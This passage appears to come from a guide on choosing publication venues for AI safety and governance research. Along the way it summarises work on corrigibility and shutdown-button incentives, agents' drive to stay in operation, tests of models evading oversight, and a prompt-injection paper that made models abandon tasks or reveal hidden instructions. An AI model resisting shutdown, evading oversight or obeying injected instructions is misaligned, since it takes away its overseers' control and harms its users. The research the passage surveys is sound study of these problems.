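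FAccT has nevertheless published work by researchers who worry about catastrophe. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues, including Krueger, warned about systems that pursue goals, plan far ahead and act directly on the world with few instructions. They presented this as an extension of the FAccT community's work on anticipating harm, and stressed that the harms could fall on marginalised groups and that people remain responsible for them. A paper framed this way has a reasonable chance at FAccT, but one that opens with human extinction would probably have to spend much of its length defending the choice of subject.

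Critics of safety research publish there too. Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing (2025) used the history of road safety to argue that communities should help define what safety means for AI.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The newest of these meetings deliberately brings both groups together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. The speakers included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Maria Ressa, according to the OECD. Participation was by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The meeting was partly political and ended with a ten-point call to action,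 which the advocacy group Center for AI Policy described in *IASEAI '25* (2025).

The second conference, in 2026, was closer to an ordinary academic one. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. Under the IASEAI template, authors submit anonymously and may post a preprint if they do not say where they submitted it. AAAI Press prepares the accepted papers and gives each a DOI, a permanent identifier that helps researchers cite it.

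The proceedings appeared in July 2026 with 58 items, and IASEAI's list shows a very wide scope. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and track the necessary chips. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind test whether models could evade oversight. Isaak Mengesha examines a lack of coordination in the safety policies of leading AI companies. Other papers cover privacy, companies' environmental claims, and foot complications in diabetic patients in Ontario. The volume also includes Roytburg and Miller's study of the gap between safety and ethics researchers.

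IASEAI published a proposal for a treaty to stop superintelligence alongside work on fairness. Proposals of that kind have become hard to find at AIES. But IASEAI has a short record and few academics outside the field will know its name, so a hiring committee has little beyond such papers to judge it by so far.

### Do these meetings welcome work on catastrophe?

Authors who expect hostility have some evidence for it. In a 2025 AIES keynote, the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem called it "worrying" that the debate on responsible AI had moved from ethics to safety and from harm to risk. Many potential reviewers have spent years documenting discrimination and surveillance, and some think that talk of extinction diverts money and political attention from these problems. The organisers also prefer work on real deployments, which puts forecasts at a disadvantage.

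However, a keynote speaker does not set reviewing policy, and the organisers added alignment and control to their topics only a few months later. The 2024 committee gave its best paper award to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, by Michael Feffer and colleagues, which questions how companies test their models for dangerous behaviour, a central safety subject. In both its early and recent years, AIES has also accepted governance papers from researchers whose main concern is catastrophe.

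The acceptances show that AIES is open to this work when it deals with an actual institution, company or system. AIES doesn't publish acceptance rates by topic, so it is unclear whether its reviewers would treat a good strategic forecast fairly. For a paper whose argument depends on the risk of extinction, FAccT is the riskiest choice and IASEAI is the most natural one for now.

### What an AIES paper is worth

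Computer scientists benefit most from publishing at AIES, because the full paper appears in archival proceedings from a publisher the field knows, and conference papers are the usual credential in computing. ICLR has a stronger reputation, though its acceptance rate is similar (30%, compared with 32% for AIES), and a department that hires for machine learning will usually prefer an ICLR paper. An AIES paper would count for more with a department that wants someone in AI ethics or policy.

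Publishing a full paper at AIES can be a mistake for a philosopher, because departments such as Arizona State's mainly want journal articles. A ten-page AIES paper is a refereed publication, but a journal may then reject an argument it would otherwise have accepted. Most philosophers would do better to publish only the abstract, use the reviews and discussion to improve the paper, and then submit a longer version to a journal.

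A law professor has even more reason to choose the abstract. Under rules like Lewis & Clark's, a full paper would add little towards tenure, and its ten pages leave no room for the treatment of cases and statutes that a law review expects. The professor would gain a technical reader's opinion on whether the AI works as the article assumes, which student editors can't easily provide.

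## Submitting to machine learning conferences, their position-paper tracks and workshops

Most authors who submit to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR aim for the main track. The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Authors can also submit to a position-paper track or a workshop, each with its own criteria. NeurIPS doesn't allow papers to change tracks after submission.

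### Main tracks

Conferences of this size recruit many of their reviewers from the authors who submit papers. For 2026, ICML required each main-track submission to name an author who would review other papers, unless none was qualified or available. Anyone with four or more submissions also had to review. Reviewers who neglected their reviews risked having their own papers rejected. NeurIPS (2026) starts with a milder penalty, which is that late reviewers cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they finish reviewing.

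This system supplies thousands of reviewers, nearly all of them machine learning researchers. Few philosophers or lawyers qualify, and papers without a qualified author do badly. At ICLR, about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the programme committee. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. Many of the papers were plainly poor or AI-generated, so the gap does not prove a bias against outsiders. ICLR has responded with a rule that will also affect good papers. For 2027, each author may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, so a philosopher with two papers will need a machine learning co-author for at least one of them. The organisers concede that this may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers who have published elsewhere.

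The subject area and keywords that authors choose influence who reviews their paper. Software compares the submission with reviewers' earlier publications, and reviewers bid on papers. ICML's topic list puts safety under "trustworthy machine learning", next to privacy and robustness, and puts game theory and decision theory under the theory of machine learning. The off-switch game would fit easily in this list, but the liability paper has no obvious place because no heading mentions law or policy. NeurIPS tells people who register that they need not upload publications outside its topics, so the software may have no record that a reviewer has written about tort law.

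A paper's subject area also affects whether it is accepted. Area chairs supervise the reviewers and recommend which papers to accept. In 2026, NeurIPS tried to give each chair papers from a single area. This should make decisions more consistent within a field, but a paper that falls between two fields is less likely to reach a chair who knows both.

The NeurIPS review form puts arguments without an experiment or theorem at a disadvantage. Reviewers give an overall score from 1 to 6. The description of a 5, "accept", requires "good-to-excellent evaluation", and the descriptions of both borderline scores list limited evaluation as an example of a reason to reject. A reviewer who follows these descriptions can give a governance proposal a 3, a borderline reject, even if they like it and find no mistake in it.

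The organisers know about the problem, and their handbook warns area chairs that unfashionable subjects often get unfair treatment and that not every paper needs extensive experiments. Since 2026, authors have also chosen a contribution type that tells reviewers how to apply the criteria. NeurIPS instructs reviewers not to penalise theory papers for a lack of experiments, which helps papers on the formal theory of agents. A paper whose idea is too large to validate in one paper can be submitted as "Concept & Feasibility" and support its claims partly with conceptual arguments, but it must meet a higher standard of originality and significance.

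Machine learning conferences do accept some papers that mainly make an argument. ICLR accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, for its 2024 main track. It argues that current training methods could produce systems that deceive their supervisors and seek power, and it relies mostly on other researchers' results. Machine learning reviewers could assess nearly all of the paper because it is about how neural networks learn, but they could not do the same for a paper whose central claim is about negligence.

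### Position-paper tracks

ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Both publish the accepted papers in their proceedings, so these papers are archival.

The criteria suit many conceptual arguments and governance proposals. ICML asks reviewers whether a position deserves more attention from machine learning researchers, even if the reviewers disagree with it, and lists regulation among the possible subjects. The title must start with "Position:" and state the claim. The paper must answer at least one credible opposing view in a section called "Alternative Views", and reviewers look for a call to action that says who should do what. The requirement that the position be "falsifiable" is awkward for philosophers, because it is hard to say what observation would falsify a claim about who ought to pay for a catastrophe.

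NeurIPS invites methods from other disciplines "without restriction" and lets authors state which disciplines they used, partly so that the organisers can choose suitable reviewers. The liability paper is therefore more likely to get reviewers from several disciplines than it would be in the main track. Seth Lazar, one of the position-paper track's chairs in 2026, is a philosopher. NeurIPS also warns in its call that the urgency of a position does not excuse a weak argument, which authors who write about extinction should take seriously.

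The first year of the NeurIPS position-paper track went badly for most authors. Engelhardt and Gorman's *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* reports 657 submissions. NeurIPS desk-rejected 140, considered 496 in full and accepted 40 of those, about 8%. The chairs wanted to give a few papers a lot of attention, and they turned away some excellent ones partly because the subject required specialised expertise. About 35% of reviewers did not respond, so decisions came late and some authors missed the deadlines of other conferences.

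For 2026, NeurIPS planned to bring the timetable and acceptance standards of its position-paper track closer to those of its other tracks, let authors discuss reviews with reviewers, and put more weight on the quality of the argument. The chairs also decided to recruit reviewers from the same pool as the other tracks, because some people had complained of a bias against technical papers. This change could leave a legal or philosophical paper with more reviewers who expect experiments.

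Many of the desk rejections in 2025 were of papers that combined a position with a technical method and benchmark results. Engelhardt and Gorman call these papers "semi-technical" and say they belong in a technical track. Interdisciplinary papers could be rejected for the same reason. If the authors add a small experiment to the liability paper to satisfy a machine learning reviewer, the position-track chairs may decide the paper belongs in the main track, where the experiment would look thin. The authors can reduce this risk by using the experiment as evidence for their position, but a paper whose position is that everyone should adopt its authors' test would still look semi-technical.

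The newest rule, at NeurIPS, requires position-paper authors to write the final text largely themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. In 2026, the chairs ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and desk-rejected 178 (18.4%), normally without appeal (NeurIPS, 2026). For another 123, they asked for evidence that the authors had done the work. The chairs had tested the detector on passages from ten older papers, a small sample for decisions of this weight, and it flagged none of the permitted kinds of AI editing. They accept a version history as evidence, so authors can protect themselves by drafting in a program that keeps one. ICML lets authors use AI in writing, provided they take responsibility for everything in the paper.

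Two papers that ICML accepted in 2026 show how authors can bring other disciplines into this format. In *AI Researchers Must Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and a co-author point to the growing partnerships between arms manufacturers and AI companies, and argue that researchers who concentrate on superintelligence may neglect the nearer dangers of military AI. Because arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, they want AI researchers to learn from nuclear deterrence and lead the technical work on verifying that countries keep their agreements.

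*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, by Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński, distinguishes three concepts of alignment in the machine learning literature and argues on conceptual grounds that work promoting one can set back another. It traces the conflict to different assumptions about where the danger comes from, which methods are sound and what is worth pursuing. It asks researchers to separate the general ideal of alignment from the narrower "alignment proxies" they study, to name the source of the harms they have in mind, and to state the non-technical assumptions behind their definition of alignment.

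Both papers ask something of machine learning researchers, who attend the conference, whereas the liability paper is addressed to legislators and courts. It could instead argue that capability tests are not yet reliable enough to decide legal liability, and call on researchers to measure how much the scores vary. That would be a good position paper, but a more sceptical one than originally planned.

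Forecasting papers have a chance too if they contain some modelling. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani published *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* in the same track. They fitted an S-shaped curve to data from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. They say their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The reviewers could check the curve, but they could not have known that AI progress since then would show no obvious slowdown.

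Governance and safety papers can do well in these tracks. dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) lists *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work* and *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation* among the papers that ICML chose for talks. S. Ball and P. Hackemann apparently won the track's 2026 award for a paper, listed by MCML (2026), in which they argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A position paper may still count for less than a main-track paper, because the word "Position:" in an ICML paper's title shows hiring committees which track it came from.

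### Workshops

A workshop is usually a one-day meeting attached to a conference. Teams of researchers compete to hold one, so a workshop that suits a paper one year may not exist the next. For 2026, NeurIPS received 454 valid proposals and accepted 102 workshops (22%), spread over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. At least two reviewers assessed each proposal for its scientific merit, likely impact, organisers, speakers and logistics, and the chairs then balanced the programme across research areas. ICML received 247 proposals in 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44. ICLR accepted 40 of 135 in 2026 because it had only 40 rooms.

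A team whose workshop proposal is accepted publicises the workshop, runs the programme and normally writes its own call for papers. It can recruit reviewers from any discipline, which the main tracks cannot easily do for a single subject. The AI-Native Academia workshop at NeurIPS 2026 invited policy and position papers of up to four or nine pages. Submissions were due on 29 August, with decisions promised a month later. In the NeurIPS position-paper track, the wait for decisions ran from 6 May to 24 September.

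Most of these workshops are non-archival. Authors get reviews, a dated record of their work and a day with people who work on the same problem. But most departments will not count the paper as a publication, and arXiv's computer science section does not treat workshop review as sufficient for a position paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers who recognise a submission from a workshop not to mention this in the review, so that the author stays anonymous.

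### From "Corrigibility" to technical AI governance

The best-known workshop paper on AI risk is *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. They presented it in January 2015 at a workshop on AI and ethics at the AAAI conference in Austin. A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though its existing goals give it a reason to resist.

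The paper analyses a shutdown button. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 from finishing its task and 2 from shutting down after someone presses the button. A press costs it 8, so it would give up almost that much to prevent one. Armstrong had proposed compensating the agent for the difference. If *U*ₙ is the value of normal operation and *U*ₛ the value of shutdown, the designers add

θ = E[*U*ₙ | no press] − E[*U*ₛ | press]

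to the agent's reward whenever someone presses the button. Here θ is 8, so the agent expects 10 either way and has no reason to interfere. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If maintenance costs 0.1, the agent does better to let the button break. Soares and colleagues looked at several such schemes, found that none had all the properties they wanted, and left the problem open.

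The workshop accepted "Corrigibility", which named a problem and showed that the obvious fix failed. A main-track reviewer could reasonably have asked for a solution or a system to test. The paper's title became the standard term for the problem, although the paper never had a later archival version.

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, appeared as a preprint in November 2016 and at an AAAI workshop on AI, ethics and society in February 2017. That August it reached the proceedings of IJCAI, a large general AI conference. The paper modelled part of the corrigibility problem as a game and included a proof, so ordinary AI reviewers could check the main result even if they had no interest in catastrophic risk.

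Later organisers made different choices about proceedings.

| Workshop | Conference | Year | Formal proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Ethics | AAAI | 2015 | AAAI technical report |
| SafeAI | AAAI | from 2019 | Yes |
| AISafety | IJCAI | from 2019 | Yes |
| ML Safety Workshop | NeurIPS | 2022 | No |
| Technical AI Governance | ICML | 2025 | No |

SafeAI and AISafety published their papers through CEUR, a free online series for workshop proceedings. This gave authors a permanent, citable publication, but they needed substantially new work before submitting to ICML. Many of the papers were about engineering, such as how to show that a self-driving car is safe enough. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the AIES paper on AI races, was one of SafeAI's first organisers.

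The 2022 ML Safety Workshop was non-archival and offered prizes, some for papers that explained how their results related to existential risk. One of the best papers, *Ignore Previous Prompt* by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, showed that a user could type instructions that made a language model abandon its developer's task or reveal the developer's hidden instructions. Researchers have cited it widely as an early study of prompt injection, so a workshop paper can have a large influence without appearing in proceedings. But this paper had an advantage that an argument about liability would lack, because anyone could try the attack in a few minutes.

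The Technical AI Governance workshop, at ICML in Vancouver in July 2025, was closer to interdisciplinary work. It covered the technical side of regulation, such as how an auditor could examine a model or how a government could verify what a company had trained. NeurIPS has no workshop of that name in 2026. Only one of its 102 workshop titles contains the word "governance", that of AI-Native Academia, which is about governing conferences. Anyone with a governance paper has to look to workshops on neighbouring subjects, such as those on the safety of AI agents (in Sydney) and AI for peace (in Paris).

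### Transactions on Machine Learning Research

Authors who want an archival publication but whose work does not fit a conference can try *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022 that accepts submissions all year. Its reviewers ask whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They do not have to decide whether a paper is among the most important of the year, a test that papers on unusual subjects often fail at conferences. The journal also accepts longer papers, though they take longer to review.

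*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* did appear there, in 2025, about a year after the preprint. Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and about thirty colleagues from computer science, policy and related fields list unsolved technical problems that regulators will face. They group the problems by what is being governed (data, computing power, models or deployment) and by the task, such as assessing a system or verifying a claim about it. The paper is far too long for a conference. It is also a survey, and NeurIPS excludes literature reviews from its position track.

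TMLR may suit the two co-authors who could not agree on a venue. Lewis & Clark counts articles in peer-reviewed journals of other disciplines, so the law professor could argue that a TMLR article qualifies, while the computer scientist would have a publication in a journal that machine learning departments know. Some TMLR authors also get to present at NeurIPS, where 64 of the 88 papers in the 2026 journal track come from TMLR. But TMLR's reviewers are machine learning researchers, and they would still want evidence for a claim about how courts behave.

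### Signs of a poor fit

Papers submitted to a main track most often fail because they have too few experiments. At NeurIPS an author can spot this problem before the decision, because the area chair writes an initial summary of the reviews before the authors respond. If the area chair asks for clarification, a good response may still get the paper accepted. If the summary lists missing experiments among serious reservations, the paper will probably be rejected, since the response can include new results but the original submission remains the basis for the decision. The author can then withdraw at once and submit elsewhere. Under the position track's 2026 timetable, withdrawing after the reviews on 22 July would have saved two months of waiting for the decisions on 24 September.

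Reviews can show that a paper was submitted to the wrong subject area. NeurIPS asks each reviewer to begin with a summary that the authors would generally agree with, and to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, where 1 can mean that the paper is outside the reviewer's area. If two summaries describe the liability paper as a proposal for a new benchmark, and both give a confidence of 2, the paper has reached the wrong reviewers. The authors can tell the area chair, and should choose a different area, title and keywords next time. If a hostile review comes from a confident reviewer who summarises the paper accurately, the argument is more likely to be at fault.

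An author can get useful comments at a workshop, start another project, and still have only a four-page paper two years later, because no reviewer will tell them that the paper has stalled. The best protection is to choose the next venue before the workshop. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives 22 January 2027 as ICML's next deadline, less than six weeks after the NeurIPS workshops end on 13 December. That is seldom enough time to write a paper from scratch, though it is enough to finish one. TMLR has no deadline, so authors can easily put off submitting to it.

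## Rewriting AI risk arguments for philosophy and cognitive science journals

Philosophy journals allow much longer papers than machine learning conferences do, and they don't expect experiments. The Journal of Philosophy, one of the most prestigious, considers papers of up to 12,000 words and currently turns away experimental philosophy. A conceptual argument that would seem insubstantial at NeurIPS can therefore suit a philosophy journal. But these journals are slow and accept few papers, and they expect authors to contribute to an existing philosophical debate.

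### How philosophy journals select papers

The Journal of Philosophy publishes about thirty papers a year. Its editors look for "sustained, original contributions to meaningful debates in the field". An author who has found a new problem, even a serious one, must therefore connect it to something philosophers already disagree about.

Ergo uses triple-anonymous review, so neither the reviewers nor the editors who judge a paper know who wrote it. Its *Peer Review Policy* forbids them to search for the title online. This should help researchers without a university post, although a reputation earned on blogs will not help them. Authors choose which section to submit to, and an editor for that area decides, so a paper on AI risk will have a different editor in ethics than in the philosophy of mind.

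*Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, a journal closer to cognitive science, says in its *Editorial Procedure* that it needs two clear endorsements to accept a paper and that one recommendation to reject usually leads to rejection. This standard is hard to meet for a paper like the liability proposal, because every reviewer would have some objection to it.

PJIP (2024), a project that collects data on philosophy journals, found an average acceptance rate of 21.1% across 50 journals in 2023, but only 1.5% at *Ethics* and 2.2% at the *Philosophical Review*. The table compares the *Journal of Philosophy* with the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) and *Philosophical Studies*.

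| Journal | Period | Accepted | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Philosophy | March to May 2024 | 4 of 238 | 127 days for a rejection with comments |
| BJPS | 2024 | 10% | 71 days for a rejection with reports |
| Philosophical Studies | Authors' reports up to May 2026 | 20% | 4.2 months for a response |

The figures for Philosophical Studies come from APA Journal Surveys' *Philosophical Studies* page, where authors report their own experiences, including a few waits of more than 18 months. The true acceptance rate is probably lower than reported, since these surveys are widely believed to overstate most journals' rates, according to a 2024 analysis on the blog of the American Philosophical Association.

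The Journal of Philosophy received 403 papers in the first half of 2025 and had accepted one by 1 July, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025). This is partly a matter of timing, because leading journals almost always ask for revisions before accepting a paper, and 108 papers were still in progress. But the editors had already desk-rejected 192, nearly half.

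The rule against double submission applies here too, so an author who tried all three journals in the table and was rejected after an average wait at each would lose about eleven months.

### Muehlhauser's advice to the Singularity Institute

In 2011 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had existed for about ten years without a publication in an established peer-reviewed journal. Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, explained how it could get one. Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, had never tried to publish in a philosophy journal and was passing on what published authors had told him. He expected journal articles to impress donors, make the institute look less like a cult, answer basic questions that kept coming up, and attract useful critics. (He also listed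 reasons against journals in a later post.)

He advised authors to first learn the style of English-language philosophy, which he thought took reading hundreds of articles. They should then use the established vocabulary, or at least explain their ideas in it before arguing for a new term. A paper should open with a short overview of the field, state exactly which question it answers, and show why its answer improves on earlier ones. He also advised sending a good third draft to the philosophers whose work it discusses, who would probably read it because philosophers get so little attention.

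Muehlhauser advised newcomers to start with established but less prestigious journals and then try the major journals in their own field, such as *Minds and Machines*. After a couple of successes there, they might get into a general journal like the *Journal of Philosophy*. He warned that the process was a slog, and suggested that people with good ideas but no patience for reading the literature find a co-author who enjoys it.

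He thought the easiest way to get published was to be a respected academic or to write with one. Anonymous review should reduce the value of a famous name, but an experienced co-author still knows what reviewers expect.

A list of target journals under the post suggests *Ethics*, *Utilitas* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* for papers on superintelligence and moral theory. These are hard places to start. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* accepted 3.3% of submissions in PJIP's data, twice the rate at *Ethics*, and Daily Nous has since reported that *Utilitas* was temporarily not accepting submissions.

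### How "volition" would have to change

Muehlhauser's main example was "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a 2004 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. He had not written the paper for a journal, and Muehlhauser imagined rewriting it for one.

Yudkowsky introduces "volition" with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You choose box A because you think it holds the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, your decision is to take A, but your volition is to take B.

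Muehlhauser saw no need for a new word, because philosophers already had a large literature on informed desires, meaning what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Suppose you want box A because you think it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Philosophers would say that you want the diamond as an end and box A only as a means to it. If someone tells you where the diamond is, you will switch to box B and still want the diamond.

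But Yudkowsky also uses "extrapolation" to cover changes in our ends. He asks what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up together for longer. Growing up in different company could leave you with no interest in diamonds, which would change your end rather than correct a mistake about the boxes.

Muehlhauser wanted to keep these two processes separate, and the difference matters for AI. An AI that gives you box B is helping you get what you want now. If it withholds the diamond because a wiser version of you would not want it, it overrides what you want now, and its designers have to explain why that imagined person's wishes should count for more than yours.

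A journal version could begin with the claim that an AI should satisfy people's informed desires, and cite critics of informed-desire theories, including the philosopher David Sobel. It would then explain why information alone might not be enough, and defend a change in people's ends as a separate step. It would also replace Yudkowsky's "spread" with "uncertainty" and "muddle" with "inconsistency".

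### What the translation gains and loses

Rewriting a paper in philosophical terms lets its authors find objections that other people have already worked out. Muehlhauser had classed Yudkowsky's theory as an idealised preference theory. One reader of his post searched for the philosophical terms and found that some of their own objections to Yudkowsky's theory were standard objections to that family of theories. Muehlhauser also suspected that academics who opened the 2004 paper would stop reading when they found no reply to those objections.

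Yudkowsky doubted that journals were the best way to reach the right people. He argued that an author who published in one would still need to write "a separate essay" for readers who wanted to understand the ideas, and that even philosophers would need that essay. He had given up on one of Sobel's papers after a couple of pages. He thought the real audience was the public and competent researchers on general AI, and he was willing to ignore work that philosophers wrote only for one another.

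Muehlhauser answered that those researchers read journals such as Minds and Machines and that philosophy does not have to be obscure. Both men thought Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote clearly, so a second essay isn't always necessary.

A more serious danger is that rewriting the paper changes its idea. The literature on informed desire is largely about what is good for one person. Yudkowsky also wanted to combine the wishes of all humanity and build the result into a machine whose actions might be irreversible. A version written to fit the debate on informed desire might be accepted for its least original part.

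But vague terms can hide unfinished work. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction between means and changing ends was useful, but had left it out because the 2004 paper was not detailed enough to need it. A reviewer would probably have asked for that detail.

### The singularity and the superintelligent will

By the time Muehlhauser wrote, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had already published a long paper on superintelligence, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", by David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. Chalmers (2010) started from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine more intelligent than humans would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than any that humans could design. That machine could then design a better one still.

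Chalmers turned this argument into premises that other philosophers could dispute one at a time. He concluded that superintelligent systems would exist within centuries unless something prevented them, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them. The journal followed the paper with a symposium of 26 contributions, and Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, responded mainly to those that engaged closely with his argument. He had kept the word "singularity", which came from futurism and science fiction, but other authors might find it harder to use such a term.

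Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (Minds and Machines, 2012) defends two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

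This was close to the translation Muehlhauser had recommended. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already described "basic AI drives" in a conference paper. Bostrom restated much of that idea in terms of final and instrumental goals and related it to Hume's view of reason and desire. Philosophers could then criticise it using methods they already had, and they still do.

### Special issues and guest editors

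Philosophical Studies later devoted a special issue to AI safety. Fellows from the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) 2023 fellowship for philosophers organised it. The guest editors were the philosopher Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs CAIS. The Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 papers in what appears to be that issue, published in 2025.

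Elliott Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem" returns to the shutdown button in the workshop paper "Corrigibility". The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems showing that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even to their own disadvantage.

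Thornley also shows that patience makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent gains 10 units of value for each day it runs, and each day counts for a fraction *d* of the day before. Its future is worth 10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + …, or 10/(1 − *d*). This is 20 if *d* is 0.5 and 100 if *d* is 0.9, so the more patient agent would sacrifice up to five times as much to avoid being shut down today. Philosophers can tell from Thornley's subtitle, "an AI engineering puzzle for decision theorists", which of their existing debates the problem belongs to.

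In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety covers all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this view, research on bias, misinformation and privacy is continuous with research on catastrophe, and people should judge each effort on its merits. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers would be very different under that definition.

A special issue makes it easier for papers like these to find suitable reviewers. An author who submits in the ordinary way has to convince an editor that AI safety is a debate worth joining, and that editor may not know any reviewers who have read "Corrigibility". With a special issue, the call for papers has already established that the subject is welcome. Guest editors usually know specialists they can ask to review, and a machine learning researcher among the editors can find people to check technical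 claims. The standard of review need not change. In *CFP for Special Issue "Generative AI Companions"*, a 2026 call for an issue of Philosophical Studies, the guest editors promise the journal's usual double-blind review.

The drawback is that the same small group can end up writing, editing and reviewing the papers. CAIS ran the fellowship and its director co-edited the issue. At least four of the papers, including Thornley's, developed from drafts that the fellowship had announced, and Kirk-Giannini co-wrote another. Review is also less anonymous when specialists have already seen a draft online. But the contributors did not all agree. The issue includes David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" and J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental divergence", which challenges Bostrom's convergence thesis.

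Special issues can be slow as well. The AI safety issue's deadline was 1 November 2023, and *What is AI safety?* is dated 24 June 2025, nearly twenty months later. Philosophy and the Mind Sciences took an average of 132 days to reach a final decision on special issue papers and 42 days on other papers, according to its *Annual report 2023*. The comparison is misleading because quick desk rejections lower the average for ordinary submissions.

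Authors also have to wait for a call that fits their paper. Philosophical Studies has continued to issue calls, including one on superintelligent robots. *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots* (Gordon, 2025) extended the deadline for that call to 31 October.

### A debate to join

Authors now need to translate less than Muehlhauser expected in 2011. D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the parts of AI safety that philosophers can contribute to, including corrigibility, interpretability and scalable oversight. Someone writing about shutdown can cite Thornley and his critics and use AI safety's own terms.

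There is also a dedicated journal, *Philosophy of AI*. Guido Löhr explains in the editorial for its first volume that he and Vincent Müller founded it because existing journals covered too much outside AI or outside philosophy. It charges authors no fees. An annual series, *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, has since started.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), the first paper in the journal's first volume, starts from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity. It describes four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful, governments ban the research, the systems' goals keep them from destroying us, or people detect and disable the dangerous systems. Four commentaries and a reply appeared with the paper, so critics responded to it at once, as they had to Chalmers's.

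### Forecasts, experiments and policy detail

Cappelen and colleagues also use their four stories to estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity. If each story has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the probability is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A philosopher can check whether the list of stories is complete and whether the calculation follows from it, but has no special expertise in judging whether 50% is reasonable. A forecast that depends mainly on trends in computing power would give a philosopher much less to assess, so most philosophy journals are a poor choice for it.

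Philosophy journals can accept experiments on models when they help answer a philosophical question. The AI safety issue includes "Still no lie detector for language models", in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann test methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity. The methods failed to generalise in quite basic ways, and Levinstein and Herrmann used that failure in a larger argument about whether models have beliefs at all. A paper that only reported the failure would belong at a machine learning conference.

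Policy detail is harder to place. The liability paper could become a philosophy article on whether it is fair to make a careful developer pay for what a criminal could do with its model. That would contribute to an old debate on responsibility and luck, and a philosopher could get full credit for it. But the 200 tasks and the 60% threshold would serve only as an example, and the rules on causation and bankrupt developers would have to go to a law review.

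## Submitting to law reviews, policy journals and general science journals

American law reviews have room for the whole liability paper, including a description of a capability test, a discussion of the case law and an answer to a philosopher's doubts about fairness. Scholastica, whose software 747 law reviews use, reports that the median article submitted in 2025 had 21,656 words (*Law Review Submission Insights*, 2026). The NYU Law Review encourages articles of 20,000 to 30,000 words, while the Journal of Philosophy allows at most 12,000 words and ICML eight pages. But law students decide whether to publish the article, and they may never ask a machine learning researcher whether the capability test works.

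### How students select articles

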